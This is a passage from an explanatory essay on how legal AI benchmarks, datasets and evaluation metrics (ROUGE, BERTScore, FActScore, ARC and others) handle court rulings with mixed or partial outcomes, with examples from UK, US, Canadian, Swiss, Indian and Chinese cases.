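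The expert rejected only one of GPT-4's 260 free-text outcomes, an accuracy of 99.6%. To pass, a description had to give the outcome of every claim. The labels were accurate in 91.2% of cases, so GPT-4 could describe an outcome correctly and still mislabel it. Partial success was not the main cause, since 16 of the roughly 23 labeling errors involved claims that the worker had withdrawn. GPT-4 labeled those withdrawn claims "other", but the expert wanted "claimant loses". The judgments were easy, and 163 of them were a single page long, so 99.6% is not a fair estimate for long rulings with many claims.

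GPT-4 was inconsistent when a tribunal upheld a claim but reduced the award because the worker was partly to blame. It labeled some of these cases "wins" and others "partly wins". Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues considered both labels defensible but accepted only "partly wins", for consistency. They still accepted "wins" when a worker received less money than requested, because the judgments do not always state the amount requested.

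In early trials, GPT-4 also found mixed outcomes that did not exist. A tribunal may decide liability, compensation and costs in separate judgments, and the later ones often recount claims it has already settled. GPT-4 listed those old claims alongside the new one, which could turn a clear win or loss into "partly wins". The researchers solved this by instructing it to leave out claims decided earlier. In a case with 14 claimants, GPT-4 gave the outcomes for the first two and then wrote that the information for the others "can be similarly organised". Several versions of the prompt failed to fix this, and the researchers accepted it as a limitation.

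### Predicting partial success

The same Cambridge group used GPT-4's extractions to build a prediction test, described in *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024). They gave models the facts and claims from tribunal cases, without the decision, and asked them to predict one of the four labels. A legal expert had labeled the 1,371 test cases after reading the full judgments, and 305 of them (22%) were partial wins. Two law PhD students specializing in employment law made predictions from the same facts and claims.

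BERT and T5, two older and smaller language models, were trained on about 12,000 labeled cases, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given only a few examples from similar disputes. The table shows the score for the best version of each model and the average score for the two students.

| Predictor | Accuracy, all cases | Precision, "partly wins" | Recall, "partly wins" | F1, "partly wins" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
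| Law PhD students | 69% | 55% | 30% | 0.39 |
| T5 | 62% | 54% | 7% | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 36% | 31% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 36% | 54% | 0.43 |
| BERT | 45% | 38% | 36% | 0.37 |

T5, a real counterpart to System A, was the most accurate model overall but found only about 20 of the 305 partial wins. It drops to third when wins, losses and partial wins count equally, with an average F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for GPT-3.5. This average leaves out "other", which had only 11 test cases.

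GPT-4 had a higher F1 score on partial wins than the students. Xie and colleagues thought this might show that GPT-4 could handle complex litigation with several claims or parties. A simpler explanation is that it predicted partial wins more often. Based on the precision and recall scores, GPT-4 predicted about 460 partial wins and the students about 165, when there were 305. GPT-4 found more of the partial wins than the students, but nearly two-thirds of its "partly wins" predictions were wrong.

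Xie and colleagues then merged "wins" and "partly wins" into one label. Accuracy rose from 69% to 81% for the students, from 62% to 72% for T5 and from 54% to 68% for GPT-4. It rose because the predictors no longer had to tell a full win from a partial one. Results from a benchmark with only the merged labels would not have shown how hard that distinction was.

Even a prediction test can partly measure reading, because the facts in these datasets come from judgments, which judges write after they have decided. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using fact summaries from the earlier tribunal project. In 289 of 1,128 test claims (26%), at least one of two annotators thought that the supposedly neutral text revealed the outcome. Most of the models in the study did better on those claims.

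Watson and colleagues then trained a simple model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". It reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.56, compared with about 0.51 for legal experts who had the full text that the other models used. The same kind of model trained on all the phrases scored 0.62, and retraining it without the 200 suspect phrases lowered its score only slightly. They concluded that models use such clues but can also work without them. That they can work without them is less certain, because a language model picked the phrases. On a sample of 30, it agreed with one human reviewer 67% of the time and with the other only 53%, so some clues probably remained.

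*PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the prediction task to patents. When a US patent examiner rejects an application, the applicant can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which may uphold all, some or none of the rejection. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the sentences of about 15,000 decisions by whose view they expressed, removed the Board's own opinion, and asked nine models to predict the outcome from the applicant's and examiner's arguments. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so some of the Board's sentences may have remained in the text the models were given.

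When outcomes were grouped into a few broad labels, OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model at 59%, but its macro-averaged F1 was only 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest macro-averaged F1, 0.24, with an accuracy of 51%. Upstage's Solar Pro 2 was 54% accurate with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.14, which is what one would expect from a model that nearly always gives the most common answer. The gaps between accuracy and F1 show that the models struggled with rare outcomes, but the F1 average also covers rare results other than appeals affirmed in part, such as the Board adding a new ground of rejection, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from partial affirmances.

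### How labels lose partial outcomes

A model cannot be trained or scored on a distinction that the labels leave out. The raw records behind *PILOT-Bench* describe partial outcomes in many ways, including "affirmed in part", "affirmed/reversed in part" and "reversed in part". Jang and colleagues merged these variants into "Affirmed-in-Part". Merging them is reasonable in that all three can describe a decision that upholds some rejections and overturns others. But the label does not show which of the application's numbered claims survived, and each claim defines part of what the inventor wants to protect. A decision that saves the applicant's most valuable claim gets the same label as one that saves only a minor variation. Jang and colleagues also left out dissents and concurrences, because competing reasons could make the label ambiguous.

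The appeals database simplifies rulings in other ways. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec sorted a small number of unusual opinions, including plurality opinions, into three standard types: majority, concurrence and dissent. This affects few cases, but the standard types don't show when a court agreed on a result without agreeing on a reason, as in *Bakke*. In about 15% of the hand-coded cases, coders had recorded two equally important issues, each with its own ideological direction. The model reported only one issue and got credit if it matched either, so it could be scored as fully correct after capturing half of a split ruling. One of the two codebooks has no "mixed" option for ideological direction, so when scoring the model on it, Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec dropped the roughly 1,650 cases that human coders had called mixed.

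Even a correct disposition code can leave out a split outcome. If a trial court upholds a contract claim and dismisses a fraud claim, and the appeals court agrees on both, the disposition is "affirmed", which the database counts as a win for the respondent. A summary based on that code would be accurate about the appeal but would omit that each side had won something.

Labeling each claim separately avoids much of this problem. Watson and colleagues divided 13,253 tribunal judgments into 33,158 claims, an average of 2.5 per judgment, and labeled the result of each one. A worker who won on unpaid wages and lost on discrimination then has one win and one loss. But the only labels were "win", "loss" and "other", so a claim that succeeded in part had no label of its own.

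The three labels also don't show a claim's procedural stage. For the test claims, an expert first chose among 11 detailed outcomes, which Watson and colleagues then merged into the three labels. "Loss" covers claims that failed on the evidence, were filed too late or were settled, so a worker who accepted a generous settlement counts as having lost. "Other" includes claims that the tribunal allowed to continue to another hearing and cases transferred elsewhere. The detailed outcomes would have preserved these distinctions, as could a dataset for training summarizers.

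## The datasets and reference summaries used to build and test summarizers

A legal summarization dataset pairs each ruling with a reference summary, usually written by a person. To train a model, researchers give it a ruling and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce the reference summary, word by word. To test the model, they have it summarize rulings it was not trained on and score how closely its summaries match the references.

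Training and testing with reference summaries can both favor summaries that reduce a split ruling to one outcome. Suppose the reference for *Bartz* were "Training language models on copyrighted books is fair use." A model trained on thousands of pairs like this would learn to give only one outcome, even if it could find the others. In testing, a fuller summary that mentioned the coming trial over pirated copies would match the reference less closely and might score lower. A careful writer could still produce such a reference, because many reference summaries exist to help lawyers find relevant cases, and one legal point may be enough for that.

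### Supreme Court syllabuses

The US Supreme Court publishes an official summary, called a syllabus, with its opinions. Frank Wagner, who prepared these summaries as the Court's fifteenth Reporter of Decisions, describes the work in *How Not to Write a Syllabus* (2013) as boiling an opinion down to its essence. He thought a syllabus must be accurate but need not be comprehensive, because one that covered every point would be almost as long as the opinion.

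The length of a syllabus depended mainly on the justice who wrote the majority opinion. John Paul Stevens and Antonin Scalia often suggested ways to shorten theirs. Ruth Bader Ginsburg often added facts and reasoning to hers because she believed that busy judges and lawyers often have time to read only the syllabus. A Scalia syllabus might therefore have omitted a condition that Ginsburg would have kept, and a model trained on syllabuses learns from both kinds.

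A syllabus is not part of the ruling, as the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). The federal government's lawyers had cited the reporter's headnote, as the syllabus was then called, from an earlier case, *Hawley v. Diller*, because it was more favorable to them than the decision itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Explaining the First Citation in Every Supreme Court Slip Opinion* quotes the Court as saying that a headnote "is not the work of the court" and gives only the reporter's understanding of the decision. The Court added that this headnote misstated the scope of *Hawley*. Every syllabus now carries a notice from the Court, citing *Detroit Timber*, that it is not part of the opinion.

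J. C. Bancroft Davis, the reporter who wrote the *Hawley* headnote, had departed even further from the opinion in *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886). He wrote in the headnote that corporations are persons entitled to equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment, but the unanimous opinion did not mention the question. Davis took the point from a remark Chief Justice Morrison Waite made before oral argument. Waite confirmed the wording and let Davis decide whether to print it, while noting that the justices had avoided the constitutional question in their decision. Later rulings still cited the case for the rule.

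The majority opinion's author must approve a modern syllabus before publication, which should catch such errors. Wagner sometimes heard from readers who insisted that a syllabus had misread its opinion, and each time the author's chambers approved the text again without changes. These reapprovals are good evidence that the syllabuses were accurate, but not that they were complete.

### CaseSumm

For *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) collected about 25,600 Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019 with their syllabuses. The average opinion has 2,612 words and the average syllabus 314. They used software to extract the syllabuses from scanned volumes and checked 100 by hand. Ninety-six were perfect and four were cut short, which could leave the last holdings out of a reference summary.

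The experiments used only the 6,683 pairs whose syllabus contains the word "Held:". Modern syllabuses give the facts first and then, after "Held:", the issues and the Court's conclusions. This format can record a mixed outcome clearly. *McConnell v. FEC* (2003) dealt with eleven lawsuits against a campaign finance law, parts of which a lower court had struck down. In FindLaw's copy of the syllabus, the first sentence after "Held:" states that the Court affirmed in part and reversed in part, and the text then identifies which justices delivered the Court's opinion on which parts of the law.

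Heddaya and colleagues removed concurring and dissenting opinions from the models' input, because a syllabus is meant to summarize the majority opinion. That is sensible for most cases, but for a ruling like *Bakke* it would remove much of the text that shows which justices agreed on what.

They tested GPT-4 Turbo without further training. They also tested Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, before and after training it on 5,455 of the syllabuses. Both models date from late 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the results are more useful for judging the references than for estimating how often a model errs today.

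Second- and third-year law students then compared five summaries of each opinion without knowing where they came from. These were the official syllabus, summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and the trained Mistral, a commercial summary from Westlaw, and one from Oyez, a free website about the Court. The students ranked them on how well they included relevant information and excluded irrelevant information, how clear they were, and how much they sounded like a lawyer's work. They also counted false statements.

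The students generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, even for how well they included relevant information. The official syllabuses did no better than the AI summaries on any of the four rankings. GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were about as accurate as the syllabuses and Oyez's summaries, while about 20% of the trained Mistral's had at least one factual error. But automatic scores, which measured each summary's similarity to the syllabus, were mostly higher for the trained Mistral because it had learned to write like a syllabus.

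The sample of 57 readings of 33 cases was too small to reliably detect differences smaller than about half a place in the rankings. Rankings are also relative, so the best of five summaries may still omit an outcome. The students' preference for GPT-4 Turbo on completeness is surprising because its summaries averaged 321 words and the syllabuses 750. The extra words in the syllabuses may have been mostly detail that the students did not consider relevant, or readers who rank five summaries on general impressions may not check each one for every holding. The study did not record which holdings each summary kept, so its data can't show which explanation is right.

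The summary lengths give some reason for concern about rulings with many parts. Longer opinions tended to have longer syllabuses, with a correlation of 0.68 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was only 0.09 for GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and 0.18 for the trained Mistral's. If a long opinion decides more questions and the summary grows very little, each question gets less space. The prompt may be partly responsible in GPT-4 Turbo's case, since it specified a "concise, neutral summary" covering the reasoning, main points of law, conclusions and implications, but did not require the result on every issue.

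### What the models got wrong

Heddaya and colleagues checked the summaries that students had flagged against the original opinions. The trained Mistral made the more obvious errors. It described a law school applicant as Black when the opinion implied that he was white, and changed the case name *Sherbert v. Verner* to "Sherbert v. Velelline". In another summary, it wrote that the police had held a man incommunicado for several days after he signed a statement, but in the opinion those days ran from his arrest.

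It also misstated a case's procedural history. In a 1983 death penalty case, it wrote that a federal trial court had ruled for the prisoner and found Texas's death penalty scheme unconstitutional. That court had postponed the execution while it considered his arguments, but then rejected them all and lifted the postponement. The model may have treated the temporary order as the final result. A reader would think the wrong side had won in the lower court and so misunderstand what the Supreme Court was reviewing.

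GPT-4 Turbo's errors were subtler. Summarizing a 1974 case about a state law protecting the flag, it wrote that the Court had rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol. The Court had assumed for the sake of argument that this interest was valid, and still found the law unconstitutional as applied to the defendant's conduct. GPT-4 Turbo presented a question the Court had left open as decided. An outcome table would mark the question "undecided", a distinction that would matter to a state defending a different flag law.

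Whether a summary contains an error is sometimes a matter of judgment. GPT-4 Turbo described a federal accounting board as a body that "oversees the audits of public companies". Heddaya and colleagues counted this as an error because the board governs the accounting industry more broadly, including hiring and professional ethics. But the description seems true, if incomplete, and could reasonably count as an omission or as no error at all. Heddaya and colleagues have no separate category for debatable cases like this, or for errors caused by ambiguity in the opinion itself. Mixed rulings probably produce many of both, since graders have to decide how much of a condition a summary must repeat.

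### Canadian, Swiss and Indian rulings

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, used a corpus of 1,049 cases from CanLII, a free database of Canadian law. Annotators had labeled sentences as issues (legal questions in the case), reasons (the court's justifications) or conclusions (the court's decisions on the issues). The rulings average 4,382 words and the human-written reference summaries 273. Labeled sentences make up less than 8% of the rulings but about two-thirds of the summaries, so a summarizer has to find a few important sentences in a long text. The open models that Elaraby and Litman tested covered between 45% and 73% of the labeled content on average.

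The labels separate questions from answers, which lets a researcher check whether a summary kept each conclusion. But they don't identify mixed outcomes. One sample conclusion, which assigns 10% of the fault for a car accident to the defendant and 90% to the plaintiff, has the same label that a sentence dismissing an entire lawsuit would have. To select only the mixed rulings, someone would have to read the conclusions and work out whom each one favored.

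Switzerland's headnotes have a narrower purpose. They help lawyers find relevant cases, and they highlight the legal principles that made a decision important enough to publish as a leading case. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge*, Rolshoven, Rasiah and colleagues (2024) assembled about 20,000 leading decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 1954 to 2024, each with a headnote written by clerks and judges in German, French and Italian. The decisions are on average about 26 times as long as their headnotes. A good headnote that short can state a principle without reporting who won or which claims failed. The dataset records the year and area of law of each decision, but not whether the outcome was mixed.

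Rolshoven and colleagues also show how a test that treats the reference as perfect can penalize useful additions. They had a model judge and two lawyers grade AI headnotes against the official ones without seeing the decisions themselves. The graders were supposed to deduct points for any departure from the official headnote. A third lawyer then studied six of the decisions in full and found that one model, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the Swiss headnotes, had cited the European Convention on Human Rights where the official headnote had not. The lawyer considered the citation relevant, but the main grading method would have counted it as a fault. The same method could penalize a summary for including an outcome or condition that the official headnote omits.

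The third lawyer also found errors that matter for mixed rulings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote readable headnotes that captured the core of the judgment, but some statements contradicted or oversimplified parts of the decision. The trained Qwen model sometimes inferred conclusions that the court had not stated. DeepSeek R1 came close to the official headnotes in coverage but often included too much detail for a headnote. Six decisions are too few to compare the models, all of which are now old. Still, the complaint about DeepSeek R1 shows that using references written to help people find cases can discourage the detail that readers of a mixed ruling need.

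Indian courts mostly write in English, which more than 80% of the population does not know well. Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, tried to improve summaries in English and Hindi by training models further on Indian legal texts. They used MILDSum, a dataset they introduced in 2023, which contains 3,122 judgments in English and summaries that legal practitioners wrote in both languages. The English summaries average about 750 words, much longer than a Swiss headnote. The summaries are meant to tell people what a court decided as well as to help lawyers search.

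The English summaries in MILDSum often quote whole sentences from the judgments. About 90% of their words belong to passages copied from the source, and these passages are on average much longer than in the Swiss headnotes. A sentence copied whole keeps the court's qualifications, but a condition in the next sentence can still get lost, and the quoted sentence may have come from the judge's account of a party's argument. Datta and colleagues use automatic checks to compare a summary's wording with the reference, test whether its sentences follow from the judgment, and look for names that the judgment does not contain. None of these checks counts the outcomes a summary kept.

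Multi-LexSum, released in 2022, covers about 4,500 US civil rights lawsuits with summaries at several lengths. Its summaries draw on many documents from a lawsuit rather than a single ruling. That same year, other researchers released sets of Indian and UK Supreme Court judgments with summaries.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the references | Purpose of the references | Are mixed outcomes marked? |
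|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseSumm | 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions | Court staff, with the justices' approval | A convenient official summary | No, though the syllabus may give a split disposition |
| CanLII corpus | 1,049 Canadian cases | Human writers | A summary of the case | No, but conclusions have their own label |
| Swiss headnotes | 20,000 leading decisions | Clerks and judges | Finding cases and their legal principles | No |
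| MILDSum | 3,122 Indian judgments | Legal practitioners | A summary in English and Hindi | No |

### One-sentence holdings

Judges also summarize each other's rulings. When they cite an earlier case, they often add a few words in parentheses that begin with "holding that" or "explaining that". Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case database CourtListener, began collecting these parentheticals in 2022. Lissner reported over a million of them for 370,000 opinions in *Important Opinions on CourtListener are Now Summarized by the Top Experts*. Software finds the citations, discards poor summaries and groups similar ones. It then ranks them by factors including group size and the importance of the opinion in which the summary appears.

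The top parenthetical for *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) states that the First Amendment bars the government from suppressing political speech "based on the speaker's corporate identity". Lissner called it "Spot on", and it does capture what made the case famous, but it covers only one of the two challenges in the case. According to FindLaw's copy of the syllabus, Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation that had made a documentary critical of Hillary Clinton, challenged both the ban on corporate spending and the rules requiring disclaimers and disclosure. The Court struck down the ban and upheld the rules. Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) notes that Justice Clarence Thomas would have struck down the disclosure requirements too.

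When a judge cites Citizens United in a dispute over a speech ban, the parenthetical can fairly leave out the disclosure ruling, which doesn't matter there. That parenthetical would be a poor reference summary, because someone who read nothing else might conclude that Citizens United had won on every issue, or that a corporation could now pay for political advertising without disclosing it. A single sentence can cover both outcomes: "The government may not ban independent political spending by corporations, but it may require disclaimers and disclosure."

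The full collection is less one-sided than its top entries. CourtListener had 1,732 parentheticals for *Strickland v. Washington*, a case about ineffective defense lawyers, sorted into 214 groups. The top group explains how a defendant shows that a lawyer's errors affected the result but omits that the defendant must also show that the lawyer performed deficiently. Other groups can cover that point, so a researcher could use them to find holdings that a short summary missed. But because the ranking depends partly on group size, it favors the holding that later courts cite most, and a holding that few courts have needed may not appear at all.

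A sentence can also become so general that it hardly describes the ruling. The holding entry in the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2003) states that the First Amendment does not protect all political speech from the government. That would be true of many other cases, and it doesn't identify which parts of the campaign finance law survived. The entry then adds that the Court affirmed in part and reversed in part, which at least shows that the outcome was mixed.

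CaseHOLD, a benchmark from 2021, contains more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions about case holdings. Each question shows the model a passage in which a judge cites a case, with the statement of the holding removed, and asks it to choose the missing statement from five options. The four wrong options come from other citations. The benchmark tests whether a model can match a holding to the legal discussion around it, but not whether the holding is complete, because the correct answer is whatever the citing judge wrote. For *Citizens United*, a model could get full marks by choosing a statement that covers only the half of the holding about corporate speech.

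### The missing test for mixed rulings

None of these datasets was designed to test summaries of mixed rulings, but researchers could assemble such a dataset from existing material. They could start with the "Held:" syllabuses in CaseSumm, where a search for "affirmed in part" would find many rulings like *McConnell*. The search would miss rulings like *Kadrey*, where one side wins but the conditions limit the result, and those where an appeals court affirms a judgment that was itself split. Many of the federal appeals cases that Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec used were hand-coded as mixed, but the codes do not include a reference summary or a list of what each side won.

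Heddaya and colleagues matched their test cases with the Supreme Court Database, which records details such as the type of case, to see whether some kinds of cases produced worse summaries. The automatic scores varied little except over time. They report no separate result for mixed dispositions. Such a result might not have helped, because a score based on shared wording could miss the difference between a summary that gives both outcomes and one that gives only the first. A proper test would need lawyers to write a table of outcomes for each ruling.

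## Ways to measure whether a summary keeps every outcome and condition

Even with a table of outcomes, a researcher has to choose how to compare a summary with it. For a summary, precision is the share of its content that is right, and recall is the share of what matters that it contains. A summary can flatten a split ruling and still have perfect precision, so a metric that measures only precision will miss the problem. Three short summaries of *Bartz* can serve as test cases:

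- Reference: "Training on the authors' books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but Anthropic must face trial over the pirated copies in its library."
- Partial: "Training on the authors' books and scanning purchased copies were fair use."
- False: "Training on the authors' books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, and Anthropic need not face trial over the pirated copies in its library."

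The partial summary is true but, like Bloomberg Government's headline, leaves out the pirated copies. The false summary mentions them but states the opposite of the actual result.

### Shared words and similar meanings

ROUGE, a family of metrics from 2004, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. All 12 words of the partial summary appear in the 24-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 100%. Its recall is only 50%, which reflects the omission, and its F1 score is 0.67. But the false summary contains 22 of the reference's 24 words and has an F1 score of 0.90. It scores far higher than the partial summary because swapping "must" for "need not" changes very few words.

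BERTScore, from 2020, uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This scores paraphrases more fairly, but it is a poor test of outcomes, since words for opposite results, such as "granted" and "denied", tend to appear in similar contexts and so get similar numbers. It can also understate omissions. The reference's "pirated copies" might pair with "purchased copies" in the partial summary and add to its score, although that summary does not mention piracy.

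*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese criminal case in which the court convicted a man of theft for secretly entering a home and taking property worth about a million yuan. In a second text, the conviction was for fraud, under a different article of the criminal code. That text still scored 0.70 on ROUGE-L and 0.91 on BERTScore, largely because criminal judgments share so much standard wording.

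### Entailment, questions and atomic facts

SummaC, from 2022, uses a model to estimate entailment, meaning whether the summary must be true if the source is true. The model compares the two sentence by sentence or as whole documents. The partial summary should score well because both of its claims follow from Judge Alsup's order. The false summary should lose points for its claim about the trial.

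A researcher can also reverse the check and test whether each outcome in the table follows from the summary. The partial summary then fails on the pirated library, because a reader couldn't infer that outcome from it. So the direction of the check matters more here than the quality of the entailment model.

The results of question-based metrics also depend on which text the questions come from. A program writes questions, answers them from both the summary and the ruling, and compares the answers. If it writes the questions from the summary, they might include whether scanning purchased books was fair use, and the partial summary's answers will all match the ruling's. If it writes them from the ruling, they should also include whether Anthropic must face trial over the pirated copies. The partial summary doesn't answer that question, which is an omission, and the false summary gives the wrong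 answer, which is a contradiction.

Questions based on an outcome table would therefore test for flattening fairly directly. The method could still fail if the program generated no question about a condition such as the destroyed paper copies. If the case is famous, the model answering the questions might also draw the result from its training data, and the summary would then be scored as containing information it lacks.

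FActScore, from 2023, breaks a text into atomic facts and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. The partial summary contains two facts, that training was fair use and that scanning was fair use. The order supports both, so the summary scores 100%. The false summary scores 67% because one of its three facts is wrong. FActScore correctly ranks the partial summary above the false one, but it gives a perfect score to a summary that leaves out the pirated library.

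### Checklists and expert ratings

*ExpertLongBench* (2025) checks legal summaries against a 26-item list, with items such as the type of counsel and the legal basis of the case. A grader marks each item as fully addressed or not. For an item like the court's rulings, this yes-or-no mark can't show that a summary gave two outcomes out of three.

*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) keeps the 26 items but lets each one hold several values, because 76% of the extracted items had more than one. Its summaries cover whole civil rights lawsuits, which can run to dozens of documents, rather than single rulings. A model extracts the values from the summary and from an expert's reference, then compares them. For an item with one value, the summary gets half credit if either version contains the other. A summary that gave the result as "fair use" when the reference had "fair use because the paper copies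 were destroyed" would probably get 0.5.

This method measures both precision and recall. The best model that Dou and colleagues tested had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3, and a precision-only metric would not show the lower recall. However, the total score pools the values from all the items, so the judge's name can count as much as an outcome. Dou and colleagues also found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts that fit none of the checklist's 26 items, such as whether the case was closed, and they had to score those facts separately.

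People who grade summaries by hand can rate completeness and accuracy separately. Datta and colleagues asked a law expert to rate each summary from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved important information, and again on its consistency with the judgment. *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), which covers Indian consumer cases, has one rating for oversimplification and another for whether the summary states the relief correctly. The partial summary of *Bartz* could get a 5 for consistency and a 2 for important information. A researcher would know from the 2 that something was missing, but not what it was.

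### The ARC score

Elaraby and Litman designed the ARC score to measure how much of a ruling's important argument a summary keeps. It requires someone to mark the important arguments first. In their Canadian cases these are issues, reasons and conclusions. The calculation then has four steps:

1. GPT-4o breaks each important argument into atomic facts.
2. An entailment check removes any fact that does not follow from the argument.
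3. A model judge compares each remaining fact with the summary and marks it as supported, missing or contradicted. A supported fact counts as 1 and any other as 0.
4. A program averages the facts within each argument, and then averages the arguments.

If there are R important arguments, and the summary supports k of the n facts in each one, the formulas are:

Coverage of one argument = k ÷ n

ARC score = (k₁/n₁ + k₂/n₂ + … + k_R/n_R) ÷ R

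Suppose a ruling has two important arguments, one with four facts and one with two. A summary that supports all four facts in the first argument but only one in the second has an ARC score of (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75. Pooling the six facts would give 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83. Averaging by argument keeps long reasons from outweighing short conclusions. This suits mixed rulings because a judge may decide a whole claim in a few words.

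A summary can still get a high ARC score when it misses an outcome, because the score gives reasons and conclusions equal weight. If a ruling has ten important arguments and a summary fully covers all of them except the conclusion on one claim, the summary scores 0.90. Omissions and contradictions also both count as 0, so a researcher has to look at the labels to tell whether a summary skipped an outcome or reversed it.

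GPT-4o can lose a condition when it breaks the arguments into facts. In one of Elaraby and Litman's examples, a father asked the court to cite the mother for contempt because she had denied him access. GPT-4o produced one correct fact, that he had applied to have her cited for contempt, and one garbled fact, that he had "applied for denial of access". The entailment check rightly removed the garbled fact, but that also removed the ground for the application, so a summary that left out the ground would lose no points.

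To validate the score, Elaraby and Litman used 90 summaries of legal opinions that two legal experts had rated on a four-point scale, from no important arguments covered to all of them. They dropped three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point, then compared the average rating of each of the other 87 with its scores on several metrics. They had every metric check the list of important arguments against the summary. The FActScore result below therefore comes from a version adapted to measure recall and does not show how well the ordinary version would do.

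| Metric | Pearson correlation with experts | Kendall correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.517 | 0.354 |
| SummaC, best version | 0.537 | 0.387 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.539 | 0.391 |
| FActScore, turned around | 0.549 | 0.405 |
| ARC, judged by GPT-4o | 0.593 | 0.465 |
| ARC, judged by a small DeepSeek R1 model | 0.638 | 0.509 |

A Pearson correlation of 1 would mean that the metric rose and fell exactly in line with the experts' ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the ratings that the metric accounts for, which is about 35% for ARC with GPT-4o and 29% for ROUGE-1. The Kendall correlation measures how closely the metric's ranking of the summaries matches the experts' ranking. Ignoring ties, ARC would put a random pair of summaries in the same order as the experts about 73% of the time, and ROUGE-1 about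 70%.

The correlations are modest, and ARC's lead is small. With 87 summaries, the true Pearson correlation for ARC with GPT-4o could plausibly be from about 0.44 to 0.71. Elaraby and Litman report that each correlation differs significantly from zero, but this does not show that ARC is better than ROUGE-1. For one of the two experts, a version of SummaC did better than ARC with GPT-4o. Some of the shortfall is also due to disagreement between the experts, who agreed only fairly well even after the exclusions, so no metric could have matched them perfectly.

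ARC is therefore more useful for comparing systems over many rulings than for deciding whether to rely on a single summary. Its validation also does not cover mixed rulings specifically. The experts rated how well each summary covered the arguments highlighted in a human-written reference summary. If the reference left out half of a split ruling, a summary could omit that half too and still earn the top rating.

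### Scoring what a court orders

Hu and colleagues score outcomes more directly. Their benchmark of 3,462 Chinese judgments from civil, criminal and administrative cases tests judgment writing rather than summarization. A model receives the parties, their claims and the court's findings of fact, and has to write the court's reasoning and orders. A low score may mean that the model understood everything it read but reached a different legal conclusion from the court. The scoring method could still be adapted to summaries by comparing the orders a summary reports with the orders the court made.

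Each civil or administrative case gets one label, which records whether the court upheld the plaintiff's claims, upheld them in part or rejected them. "Partially upheld" covers both a single claim that succeeded in part and several claims with different results. A model that identifies the wrong claim as successful can therefore still get full credit for answering "partially upheld".

Hu and colleagues score payments separately for each person or organization that has to pay. If the model's amount is a and the court's is b, the score is 1 − |a − b| ÷ max(a, b). For example, an answer of 80,000 yuan scores 0.8 when the court ordered 100,000. This method gives sensible partial credit for amounts and would suit summaries of rulings that divide damages between several defendants.

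The most relevant method for conditions is the one for non-monetary orders in administrative cases. A model judge lists each order with its action, its object and any stated scope or condition. It may not write only "annulled", for example, but has to identify the decision and note whether the court annulled just part of it. It then compares every order in the generated judgment with every order in the real one. Equivalent orders score 1, partly equivalent orders score 0.5 and all others score 0. A program pairs the orders so that their total, W, is as high as possible. If the court made m orders and the model wrote n, the result is:

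Score = 2W ÷ (m + n)

Suppose a court annuls a fine and orders the agency to make a new decision within 60 days. A summary that keeps both orders but omits the deadline scores 2 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.75. A summary that keeps only the annulment scores 2 × 1 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The agency and the person it fined would probably care much more about the missing order than this small gap suggests. A measure of flattening should therefore count lost outcomes and lost conditions separately.

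Hu and colleagues also instruct the model judge not to treat dismissing a plaintiff's claims as equivalent to upholding the agency's decision. The same caution applies to *Kadrey*, where the plaintiffs lost but Judge Chhabria expressly declined to hold that Meta's training was lawful. The model judge's marks closely matched the majority view of three legal professionals on 50 sample comparisons of orders. Some of the few disagreements arose because one version of an order included conditions or details that the other lacked.

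### Whether the ruling licenses the claim

None of these metrics defines when a claim without its condition should count as supported. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a stricter rule than most, which is to judge a legal claim by whether the authority behind it licenses the claim. They call this relation legal warrant. It requires that the source exist, support the claim, apply in the relevant legal context (including the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case), be current and have the legal status that the answer gives it.

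In Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example, someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot answers yes and cites the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass checks that the source exists and that it contains a 30-day limit. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label the support partial, because the source backs only a narrower claim. Partial support earns credit only if the answer narrows its claim to match.

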